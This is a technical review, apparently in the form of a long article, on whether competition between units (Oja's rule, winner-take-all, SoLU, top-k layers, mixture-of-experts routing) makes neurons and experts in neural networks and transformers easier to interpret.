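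Δd = η a(x − a·d)

This is Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982 for a single Hebbian unit. Each update is at right angles to d, so small steps keep d's length close to 1. When d has length 1, the squared error is ‖x‖² − a², so the latent with the largest positive score gives the smallest error, as winner selection in k-means requires.

The autoencoder groups inputs by direction, while k-means groups them by location. Suppose one latent wins on (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). The winner's rule settles near their average, (2.33, 0), which matches none of them. Oja's rule settles on the direction (1, 0) and reconstructs all three exactly, with the activity a giving each input's strength. Grouping by direction suits features that vary in strength, but one winner still cannot separate two features in the same input.

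This rule also gives early winners an advantage. When a latent wins, its score on the same input changes by ηa(‖x‖² − a²), which is never negative for a positive score. Suppose x has length 1, η is 0.1 and two latents score 0.60 and 0.59. After one update the winner scores about 0.64 while its rival stays at 0.59, so the gap grows from 0.01 to nearly 0.05.

Top-k SAEs usually have several winners and separate encoder weights eᵢ. The error left after reconstruction is r = x − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ, and the updates for each winner are

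Δdᵢ = η aᵢ r and Δeᵢ = η (dᵢ·r) x

The encoder stops changing on an input when dᵢ·r = 0. For directions of length 1, this means

aᵢ = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) aⱼ

The locally competitive algorithm reaches this state when λ is zero. Training therefore pushes the winners' activities toward those that inhibition matched to overlap would produce, although top-k itself ignores overlap. In the earlier three-unit example with input (1, 0, 0.5), unit 2 won with a score of 0.8 even though its feature was absent. One encoder update at η = 0.1 lowers this score to 0.7. If further updates lower it below 0.5, unit 3, whose feature is present, can win instead.

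This correction applies only to the current winners, and each latent has the same encoder weights for all inputs, so some false drive remains in superposition.

### What has no classical counterpart

Rumelhart and Zipser's units separated horizontal from vertical lines only when a label was part of the input. With backpropagation, the label can affect learning through the loss. A unit can then learn a feature that barely changes the input but matters for the output, which is unlikely with clustering alone. But a task loss rewards whatever improves the output, whether or not a person can name it. In Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example, responding to two features gave a lower loss than responding to one.

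Later layers can also undo competition. In the earlier example of Hartline's equations with K = 0.1, inhibition reduced an input of 4 to an activity of 3.59. A later layer can recover the input by adding a tenth of the other three activities: 3.59 + 0.1 × (2.48 + 1.37 + 0.26) = 4.00. As long as every unit stays active, this kind of inhibition removes no information and ordinary weights can reverse it, but inhibition that silences units is harder to reverse. Layer normalization, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size, can restore uniformly suppressed activity without any learning.

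Even with strict winner-take-all, which unit wins may have little effect on what the next layer receives. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) points out that a maxout block, which passes on only the largest of several values, is equivalent to a winner-take-all block whose units share their outgoing weights. The next layer receives the largest value but no direct information about which unit produced it. A winner-take-all block would behave almost the same way if training made its units' outgoing weights similar.

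Earlier layers can adapt to competition as well. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) added a rule that training could not change, inspired by Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The rule adjusts a unit's output according to the average activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. It can excite as well as inhibit, so it is lateral inhibition only in a broad sense. In the trained deep networks, nearly all of the weight gradient passed through the rule, and the networks learned mainly by adjusting earlier layers to steer where it acted. *ConwayNet* did not test attention-based models.

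Finally, competition within one layer of a transformer limits what that layer adds but not what the whole model can represent, because residual connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. If a feature loses the competition inside an MLP layer, the token's vector still carries it past that layer, and a later layer can use it. The gradient also flows back through the residual connections, so earlier layers can keep learning to supply the feature.

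### Evidence from ordinary networks

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues tested competition in networks trained by backpropagation. They divided each layer into blocks of two units and let only the unit with the larger value in each block pass on its activity. Errors flowed back only through these winning units. With three layers of 500 blocks, the network misclassified 1.28% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.43% for an earlier ReLU network.

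They also tested how well networks retained an earlier task. Each network learned the digits 0 to 4, then the digits 5 to 9 with a new output layer. They then restored the old output layer, tested the network on the first five digits again, and averaged the results over ten starting points.

| Kind of unit | Error on digits 0–4 before learning 5–9 | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all blocks | 1.55% | 6.12% |
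| ReLU | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function) | 1.38% | 57.84% |

Srivastava and colleagues looked for specialization by recording which units were active on at least 90% of the examples of each digit. Different digits shared fewer of these units after training than before, and similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more than dissimilar ones such as 1 and 2. This is evidence that groups of units specialized, but it does not show that each unit had its own meaning. The competition was also mild, since each input activated half of the units.

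Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, used stronger competition between larger groups. They divided layers of 512 neurons in an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules and kept only the most active module for each image. Only that module received a gradient from the classification loss. They explain that a slightly more responsive module is selected for more images, receives more gradient and becomes more dominant, and that it may eventually handle every image.

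To prevent this, they added a second loss that acts on the modules' scores before selection, so it also affects the modules that aren't selected. It rewards a clear choice for each image and even use of the modules across images. On a set of 100 image classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. These specialties, such as dogs or vehicles, are much broader than the single features that would make individual neurons readable.

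In a control, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all modules active during training and selected a single module only at test time. The modules still developed preferences for certain classes, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. So the second loss was enough to make the modules specialize, while competition during training enabled them to work independently.

### Lateral inhibition and grokking

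*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tested lateral inhibition alongside six other mechanisms borrowed from the brain. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. Leon used networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and ran many combinations of the mechanisms 20 times each. The inhibition reduced each neuron's input by 0.18 times the average activity of the other neurons.

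In the first task, the input was a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first three. The two mechanisms that mattered most were homeostasis and structural plasticity. Homeostasis adjusts each neuron's threshold to keep the neuron active on about 12% of inputs. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest 35% of the connections into the hidden layer and reselects them every ten epochs (passes through the training data).

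| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except lateral inhibition and decorrelation (a penalty on correlated activity) | 17 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| All except structural plasticity | 53 |
| Only homeostasis and structural plasticity | 22 |

Removing lateral inhibition did not slow learning on this task. In the 15 fastest combinations, about 71% of the neurons were dead on average. With only homeostasis and structural plasticity, about seven neurons were enough to reproduce the full network's decisions. This small task therefore did not need most of the dead neurons.

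The second task had four clusters of points in 40,000 dimensions, with opposite clusters belonging to the same class and 5% of the training labels wrong. Without any of the mechanisms, the network did not reach perfect test accuracy within 5,000 steps. It reached it at step 2,310 with all seven mechanisms and at step 2,571 with homeostasis alone. Lateral inhibition alone was not enough, though removing it from the full set slowed learning. When all connections stayed active, every successful combination included homeostasis. When structural plasticity kept only 35% of the connections, some networks succeeded without homeostasis.

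Leon cautions that this inhibition was simplified, with one step and no connections between particular pairs of neurons. It was also weak: if 12% of the neurons have an activity of 1 and the rest are silent, each neuron loses only 0.18 × 0.12, or about 0.02. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about inhibition that is strong enough to produce a winner or is matched to overlap.

The two mechanisms that helped most also have classical parallels. The homeostasis rule has the same form as Földiák's threshold rule, and its target of 12% is close to the 1/8 he used. Structural plasticity is a top-k competition between weights instead of activities. Both mechanisms act slowly, over many inputs, and worked in networks trained by backpropagation. But Leon trained with plain gradient descent, and a few tests with Adam, a more recent training method, generally gave worse results.

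## What happened when competition was built into transformer layers?

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made the neurons of large transformers compete by changing the function σ in the MLP layers. Many transformers use GeLU, which is roughly x·sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, the researchers replaced the sigmoid with a softmax across the whole layer and named the result SoLU:

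SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Each neuron's input is now multiplied by that neuron's softmax share, which shrinks when other neurons have large inputs. Three of the researchers' examples show the effect on a layer of four neurons:

| Input | SoLU output |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons drops to a quarter of its size. This should encourage training to give each feature its own neuron. But the competition is uniform, so the two strong neurons in the last example halve each other's activity whether or not their features overlap.

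### The normalization that restored performance

SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers then added an extra layer normalization (LN) directly after SoLU, initially to correct the scale of the activations. LN subtracts the layer's mean from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. With LN added, SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The largest, with about 50 billion parameters, performed like an ordinary model 1.01 times its size.

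The extra LN also undid part of the competition. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and LN cancels any factor that all entries share:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

In SoLU, each neuron's input affects the other neurons through the sum in the denominator. This sum changes the neurons' activity before layer normalization, which is what the Anthropic team measured, but it has no effect on the rest of the model.

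Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU reduces it to (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), and layer normalization turns this back into (1, 1, −1, −1). In a layer of 1,000 neurons, with half the inputs at 1 and half at −1, the positive neurons would have SoLU outputs of only about 0.002. A researcher could dismiss values that small, but layer normalization would again restore the original 1s and −1s.

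Some competition survives because the function x·exp(x) rises steeply. Inputs of 4 and 2 become 218 and 15, so a ratio of 2 to 1 grows to about 15 to 1. The strongest neurons also dominate the standard deviation by which LN divides every entry, so a distributed pattern stays weak whenever some neuron has a strong input. "Softmax Linear Units" suggests that features aligned with single neurons therefore dominate whenever they are present, while distributed features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

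This is close to what the classical results predict for uniform competition, where a stronger feature suppresses a weaker one even if the two do not overlap. The performance figures also fit, since suppressing distributed features hurt performance and the loss disappeared once those features could get through again. Barez and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition and conclude that a local constraint of this kind may not remove a network's incentive to compress features.

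SoLU and GeLU models may represent different things even when they perform equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports an experiment that joined the early layers of one trained model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. In models with three and four layers, performance fell more when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round. Ordinary task scores did not readily show this difference.

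### The blinded test

Some of the researchers tested whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret by judging neurons without knowing which model they came from. They compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, using 60 random neurons from each model. They spent one to two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

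| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The result for 64 layers is about 25 neurons against 20, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. Alternatively, larger models may rely more on distributed features, which would also explain why SoLU without LN hurt them more.

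The team also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LN but no SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so the softmax may account for only about half of the gain. LN is also a mild form of competition, because a very active neuron raises the standard deviation, which reduces the other neurons' outputs.

The researchers could name one neuron that responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and another that responded to numbers only when they counted people. Three neurons responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The gain seemed especially large in early layers, where the team had made almost no progress with ordinary models.

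The "die" neurons represent combinations of a word and a language, which is one of the outcomes expected from uniform competition. The researchers also saw neurons split as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. But these observations were informal, and the team did not check how often ordinary models have similar neurons.

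### What the strongest activations leave out

The blinded test has a flaw that also affects much of the later work. If a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens, 20 passages chosen for their strong activations show only a small and unusual part of its behaviour. A neuron could respond strongly to music and weakly to dozens of unrelated subjects, and still pass. The test is also poor at revealing missed cases. A neuron that seems to detect music may respond to only some music, and the judges would rarely see the passages about music that didn't activate it.

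SoLU makes this flaw more serious because it widens the gap between strong and weak activations. It can make a neuron's strongest activations look cleaner while unrelated features remain among the weaker ones. One judge, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, rated about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. All three rated about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable.

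One of the researchers looked for hidden features in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He classified about a thousand examples from different levels of the neuron's activity, measured before and after layer normalization (LN). Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LN than before it. He didn't classify the examples blind and studied only one neuron this way, but the result is what one would expect if distributed features passed through LN.

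A note later added to "Softmax Linear Units" is more pessimistic about the paper's test. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activity would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when a design is aimed at making strong activations clean. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that more neurons had one dominant feature, but weak evidence that more neurons were monosemantic. Testing the second claim requires examples from the whole range of activity, which Bricken and colleagues used in their later work on sparse autoencoders.

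### Competition during training only

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) made neurons and attention units compete during training. They added gates that score each unit, keep the k highest-scoring units and set the rest to zero. The model computes one output with the gates and one without, and training lowers the sum of the two losses. After training, they discarded the gates, which left a standard transformer.

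Normally, the losers in a top-k selection get no gradient. Ferrao and colleagues avoided this by using the hard selection to compute the output but a softmax to compute the gradient. Unit i, with gate score xᵢ, has the weight

wᵢ = exp((xᵢ − γ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((xⱼ − γ)/T)

Here T is the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores, and γ is the midpoint between them. γ cancels out, so only T matters. The highest-scoring loser always has 1/e, or about 37%, of the weight of the lowest-scoring winner, so its gate can still learn.

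The models were tiny, with eight layers and 3.6 million parameters including the gates. Ferrao and colleagues trained them on TinyStories, two million synthetic stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. For each value of k (1, 2, 4 and 8), they trained one model that chose winners layer by layer ("local") and one that first ran the whole network and then chose winners for all layers at once ("global").

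| Measure | Ordinary model | Eight self-ablating models |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit for one task | 79 | 30–70 |
| Active SAE latents per input | 7.22 | 4.01–5.48 |
| Performance preserved by the SAE (maximum 1) | 0.63 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.47–6.97 |
| L1 norm | 0.44 | 0.62–0.76 |

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, in this case working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. An automatic method that removed connections with little effect on the output left fewer connections in every self-ablating model. Sparse autoencoders trained on these models also needed fewer active latents and preserved slightly more of the original performance.

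In the first of two further tests on single neurons, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activity. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.46 in the global model with k = 2 and 0.41 in the ordinary model.

The second test used the method from *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which summarises the text that activates a neuron as a graph of tokens. Its developers had tried it on a SoLU model, whose neurons they expected to be closer to monosemantic. Ferrao and colleagues found much sparser graphs in a self-ablating model than in an ordinary one, with densities of 0.05 to 0.19 compared with 0.24 to 0.45. In the last four layers, the self-ablating model's neurons responded to three to six types of token, rather than seven or eight. There was no such gain in the first four layers.

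These measures mostly suggest clearer roles, but stronger competition did not steadily increase the benefit. As k fell from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, the local models' circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections. Each figure comes from a single model, so some of the variation may be chance. Circuit size is also an indirect measure, since a model that does the task less decisively could keep fewer connections at the same cut-off.

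Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 is as bad as guessing evenly among six tokens. Perplexity rose by 13–22% in the self-ablating models, a substantial increase for such simple stories.

The most surprising result was a higher L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which Ferrao and colleagues interpret as a fall in overall sparsity. They describe it as a norm of activations in one place and of weights in another. Either way, doubling every value would double the norm without changing how many values are zero, so the result does not show that fewer units were inactive. If the norm is of activations, more activity would not be very surprising, because training never required units that lost the competition to be inactive in the ungated output.

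This experiment is only a partial test of the prediction about uniform inhibition. The gates compare learned scores instead of activity, so a weakly active unit can win. And a feature that loses in the gated computation can survive in the ungated one.

### Top-k in the finished model

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept the competition in place after training. In all but the last two layers, they applied top-k to the hidden state, the vector each layer passes to the next for every token, and kept only the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries. This is stricter than competition inside an MLP layer, where a losing feature can bypass the layer through the residual connection.

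The researchers measured specialization by token entropy, which is how widely each entry's average activity was spread over the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in the top-k layers of 24-layer models. In the ordinary model it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the output. If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 6 to 7 equals responding equally to about 400 to 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens. The top-k entries were therefore more selective, but most still responded to far more than one word.

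The measure also favours top-k by construction, because setting weak activity to zero can lower the entropy even if an entry's underlying preferences are the same. Takahashi and colleagues offer some causal evidence too. When they increased an entry they had labelled "number", the model produced a stream of number words. They showed this kind of effect for four selected entries, so it is unclear how many others would behave as cleanly.

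Performance fell more than their description of "competitive accuracies" suggests. The table compares the largest models, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048.

| Test | Ordinary model | Top-k model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 64.1% | 32.6% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
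| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |

The WinoGrande scores are similar because both models were barely better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, the top-k model's margin over guessing was less than half the ordinary model's.

Extra width improved perplexity but did not eliminate the performance losses. Among eight-layer models, an ordinary model of width 1,024 had a perplexity of 14.67, a top-k model of the same width had 16.13, and a top-k model four times as wide had 10.16. But the wide model scored 39.4% on ARC-Easy, while the ordinary model scored 50.0%. These losses are consistent with uniform competition discarding weaker but useful features, though Takahashi and colleagues did not check which features were missing.

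*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a language model with top-k competition among its MLP neurons. The main model, with K = 8, had "highly monosemantic neurons" and scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test. Its circuits were compact enough for people to read. The loss followed a power law in width and sparsity, which implies that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

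This seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active. But their explanation depended on a shortage of neurons, which a wider layer eases. Uniform competition may therefore do less harm when there are many neurons, several winners and a residual connection around the layer.

Ordinary neurons already have some readable structure without forced competition. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether an ordinary language model matched verbs to their subjects. In another task, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as finding the state that a city is in. Each of these designs should therefore get credit only for the interpretability it adds beyond that of ordinary neurons.

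### Competition inside attention

Kotyuzanskiy and Klimov (2024), in *Homeostazis and Sparsity in Transformer*, applied k-winner-take-all to attention. An attention head gathers information from other tokens into a short vector. They kept only the largest entries in that vector, up to a fixed share, so the entries competed with one another in addition to the usual softmax competition between positions in the text.

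The translation models were trained on 29,000 English-German sentence pairs. The results below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one, with a maximum of 1.

| Entries kept | Training sentences | Validation sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.954 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.974 | 0.310 |
| 20% | 0.965 | 0.284 |

Competition helped the model memorise its training sentences but made it worse at translating new ones. Kotyuzanskiy and Klimov suggest that the discarded weak entries carried subtle patterns that the model needed to generalise. Their explanation matches the prediction that uniform competition loses weaker features, but they did not examine what the entries represented.

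Their remedy was to boost entries that had rarely won. Before the selection, they multiplied each entry by a factor proportional to

max(t) − t + min(t)

where t is the number of times that entry won over recent training steps. If three entries have won 100, 60 and 20 times, their factors are in the ratio 20 to 60 to 100. Like Földiák's threshold rule, this helps units that are active too seldom.

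With boosting, and with dropout at the output of each block, the small model's test score rose from 0.273 to as much as 0.303. Much of the improvement came from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. A medium-sized model with dropout in both places and no competition scored 0.301. Models of the same size with boosted competition in attention scored between 0.285 and 0.305, and only one of the four settings beat dropout alone. That setting had the weakest competition, keeping 90% of the entries.

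### Restricting connections instead

A different approach limits the connections between units. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

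Gao and colleagues compared circuits for 20 simple coding tasks in sparse and ordinary models with the same overall loss. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determined whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head then copied the type to the end of the string.

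The approach can also make individual weights interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also used a mild top-k on activations, so this is not a clean comparison between sparse connections and competing units. At most points in the network, they kept only the largest quarter of values by absolute size. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much made it worse. Sparser weights also allowed more units to be active without becoming polysemantic. Strong competition between units may therefore be less necessary when each unit has few connections.

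The weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and training left many neurons dead. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

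## Do competing experts become specialists?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, whole subnetworks compete to process each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation, so it shows what competition does to large units when nobody is trying to make them interpretable.

### How a router chooses

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard formulas. The router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W to get one score zᵢ per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

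z = Wx and gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), each weighted by its probability:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and the open model OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64.

An expert that the router does not select gets no gradient for its own weights, like a losing unit in a top-k layer. A small early advantage can therefore grow, as with Rossigneux and Haroun's modules, until a few experts handle almost all inputs, which is called router collapse.

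The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a descendant of the "conscience" mechanism in competitive learning. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give its common form:

L = αN Σₑ fₑPₑ

N is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of a batch that goes to expert e, and Pₑ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The constant α sets the strength of the loss and was 0.01 in the experiments. With eight experts that share the work equally, the loss is α. If one expert receives every input with a probability near 1, the loss is nearly 8α. Because fₑ comes from a hard selection, it has no gradient, so training can lower the loss only by changing Pₑ. The loss pushes Pₑ down most strongly for the experts that receive the most inputs.

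### Why collapse can last

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed how long a neglected expert takes to recover once it would be useful again. In the simplest case there are two experts. Let p be the probability of the neglected one and Δ its advantage, meaning how much the loss would fall per unit of probability moved to it. Gradient descent on the router's scores then gives

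dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

An expert with a small probability p recovers slowly because the softmax passes little gradient to its score and because a change in that score barely changes p. With a constant advantage, an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about 12 times as long to reach 5% as one that starts at 1%.

With three or more experts, recovery can be faster. If the most probable of the other experts also perform worst, they lose probability quickly and the neglected expert gains some of it. When this effect is steady, recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so starting at 0.1% instead of 1% makes recovery take about 2.4 times as long.

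Xu and colleagues also proved that collapse is temporary in a simplified model where all the experts learn toward one shared target. Every expert ends up with some probability, but the collapse can last a long time if the experts learn slowly.

They then tested how quickly a neglected expert recovers in a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer, two of them active, and no load-balancing loss. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4%. It took 796 steps on average to return to 5%, counting unrecovered runs as 1,024 steps, the length of the test. In matched runs, they removed the difference between the router gradients of this expert and its strongest rival on the class of text where the neglected expert had been most likely to win. Recovery then took 44 steps longer, which suggests that a distinct role helped the expert recover, but only slightly.

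### Similar tokens, similar experts

Preventing collapse keeps experts in use but doesn't determine what each one does. In small problems, their roles can be clear. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with eight experts on ten classes. With load balancing, most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts handled many. The number of experts nearly matched the number of classes, which is one condition for clean specialties in competitive learning, whereas language models have far more kinds of input than experts.

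Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that expert use in language models simply follows the similarity of token vectors. Since the router multiplies each vector by the same matrix, two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version, based on the directions in which token vectors vary most, and found the expected pattern in five models. The reverse does not hold, because tokens with very different vectors can still go to the same experts.

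Rumelhart and Zipser's units similarly grouped lines by shared dots instead of by direction. In a transformer, however, earlier layers learn the vectors that the router receives, so training can give similar vectors to tokens that need the same processing, even if the tokens look different.

To see whether expert use matches human categories, Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. They recorded which experts in three MoE models accounted for 80% of expert use on each solution. When two different reasoning models had solved the same problem, about 60% of the experts recorded for either solution were recorded for both. The overlap was about the same when one reasoning model had solved two different problems, and much higher when both solutions came from the same reasoning model and addressed the same problem.

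The author therefore affected expert use about as much as the problem did. This is evidence against experts specializing in mathematical topics. But they could still specialize in notation, phrasing or steps of reasoning, all of which can differ between authors.

How specialized experts appear also depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but expert use diverged once it started to answer the question. Wang and colleagues also kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on the text that followed them. Labeling an expert from prompts alone could therefore miss much of what it does.

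Load balancing may blur specialties. Suppose all the tokens in a small batch come from legal documents. Their vectors share a "legal" component that pushes them toward the same experts, but the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread them out. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues prove that near-perfect balance requires the router to ignore any component that all the vectors share. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which its developers trained with a load-balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without one. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison between the two models is only suggestive.

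### Unrelated subjects in one expert

Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert specializes in one subject. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 latents that most affected whether the router selected it. They then grouped descriptions of the latents by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its latents should fall into one cluster, whereas 20 random latents would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average.

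The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, which made them more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. A single cluster is a strict standard, since even a purely medical expert could have latents in several of the 50 clusters. But some experts combined clearly unrelated subjects, such as C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues explain this as superposition at the level of experts. A typical layer has between 8 and 128 experts, but text covers far more fine-grained subjects than that, so some subjects have to share an expert. Subjects that seldom occur together interfere less when they share, so combining unrelated subjects can work better than combining related ones. This argument closely resembles the explanation for polysemantic neurons.

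A good description of an expert may therefore have to be a list. Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert from its 45 most relevant latents, and another use the description to predict when the router would select that expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted.

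| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most relevant latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert has the largest effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting that the router selects the expert | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The lists of subjects predicted routing best, but they still left much of it unexplained.

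### Cleaner neurons inside the experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) introduced the method based on an expert's largest effects in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They reach a much more favourable conclusion, describing experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

But their test was easier. According to Lasy and colleagues, it used examples with the largest effects, and half of them were positive, so always predicting "active" would score 0.67. With the broader test, 19% of the descriptions for OLMoE experts scored zero. The SoLU neurons had a similar problem, since their strongest activations looked cleaner than the rest.

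Herbst and colleagues also examined the neurons inside experts. They tested how well single neurons in 12 models could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. The best neurons in MoE models were often nearly perfect detectors and did better than the best neurons in ordinary models. The advantage was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active. For example, neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts per token, detected concepts better than those in Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%.

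The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. A neuron inside an expert had to detect the concept only among the tokens the router sent to that expert, which can be an easier task. The researchers also kept the best result from any expert, which gave MoE models more chances of a high score. The real difference in single-neuron clarity is therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

Even so, an expert that covers many subjects can contain neurons that each respond to only one. An expert in a large model has many neurons, and one group can respond to program code while another responds to cooking. In that case the neuron may be a better unit to label than the expert.

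Chaudhari and colleagues tested the effect of expert size more directly, in toy models that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Each model was either a single network or a set of 4, 10 or 20 experts, with the same total number of parameters and a similar share of experts active. Superposition decreased as the experts became smaller and more numerous, because each feature can interfere only with others in the same expert. The single network reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

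### Experts the size of one neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert as small as a neuron. In their rank-1 experts, a single input direction d and a single output direction u do all the work:

E(x) = u · SiLU(d · x)

SiLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Each layer had 1,024 experts. The router placed tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and, for each token, selected the experts whose directions were closest to the token's.

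Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but their own results do not support this. An ordinary MLP neuron also has one input direction and one output direction, and it can still respond to several features. To label the 8,192 experts in the model's eight layers, they listed the ten words that each expert's output promoted most:

- About 15% were monosemantic, such as one that promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".
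- About 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into endings.
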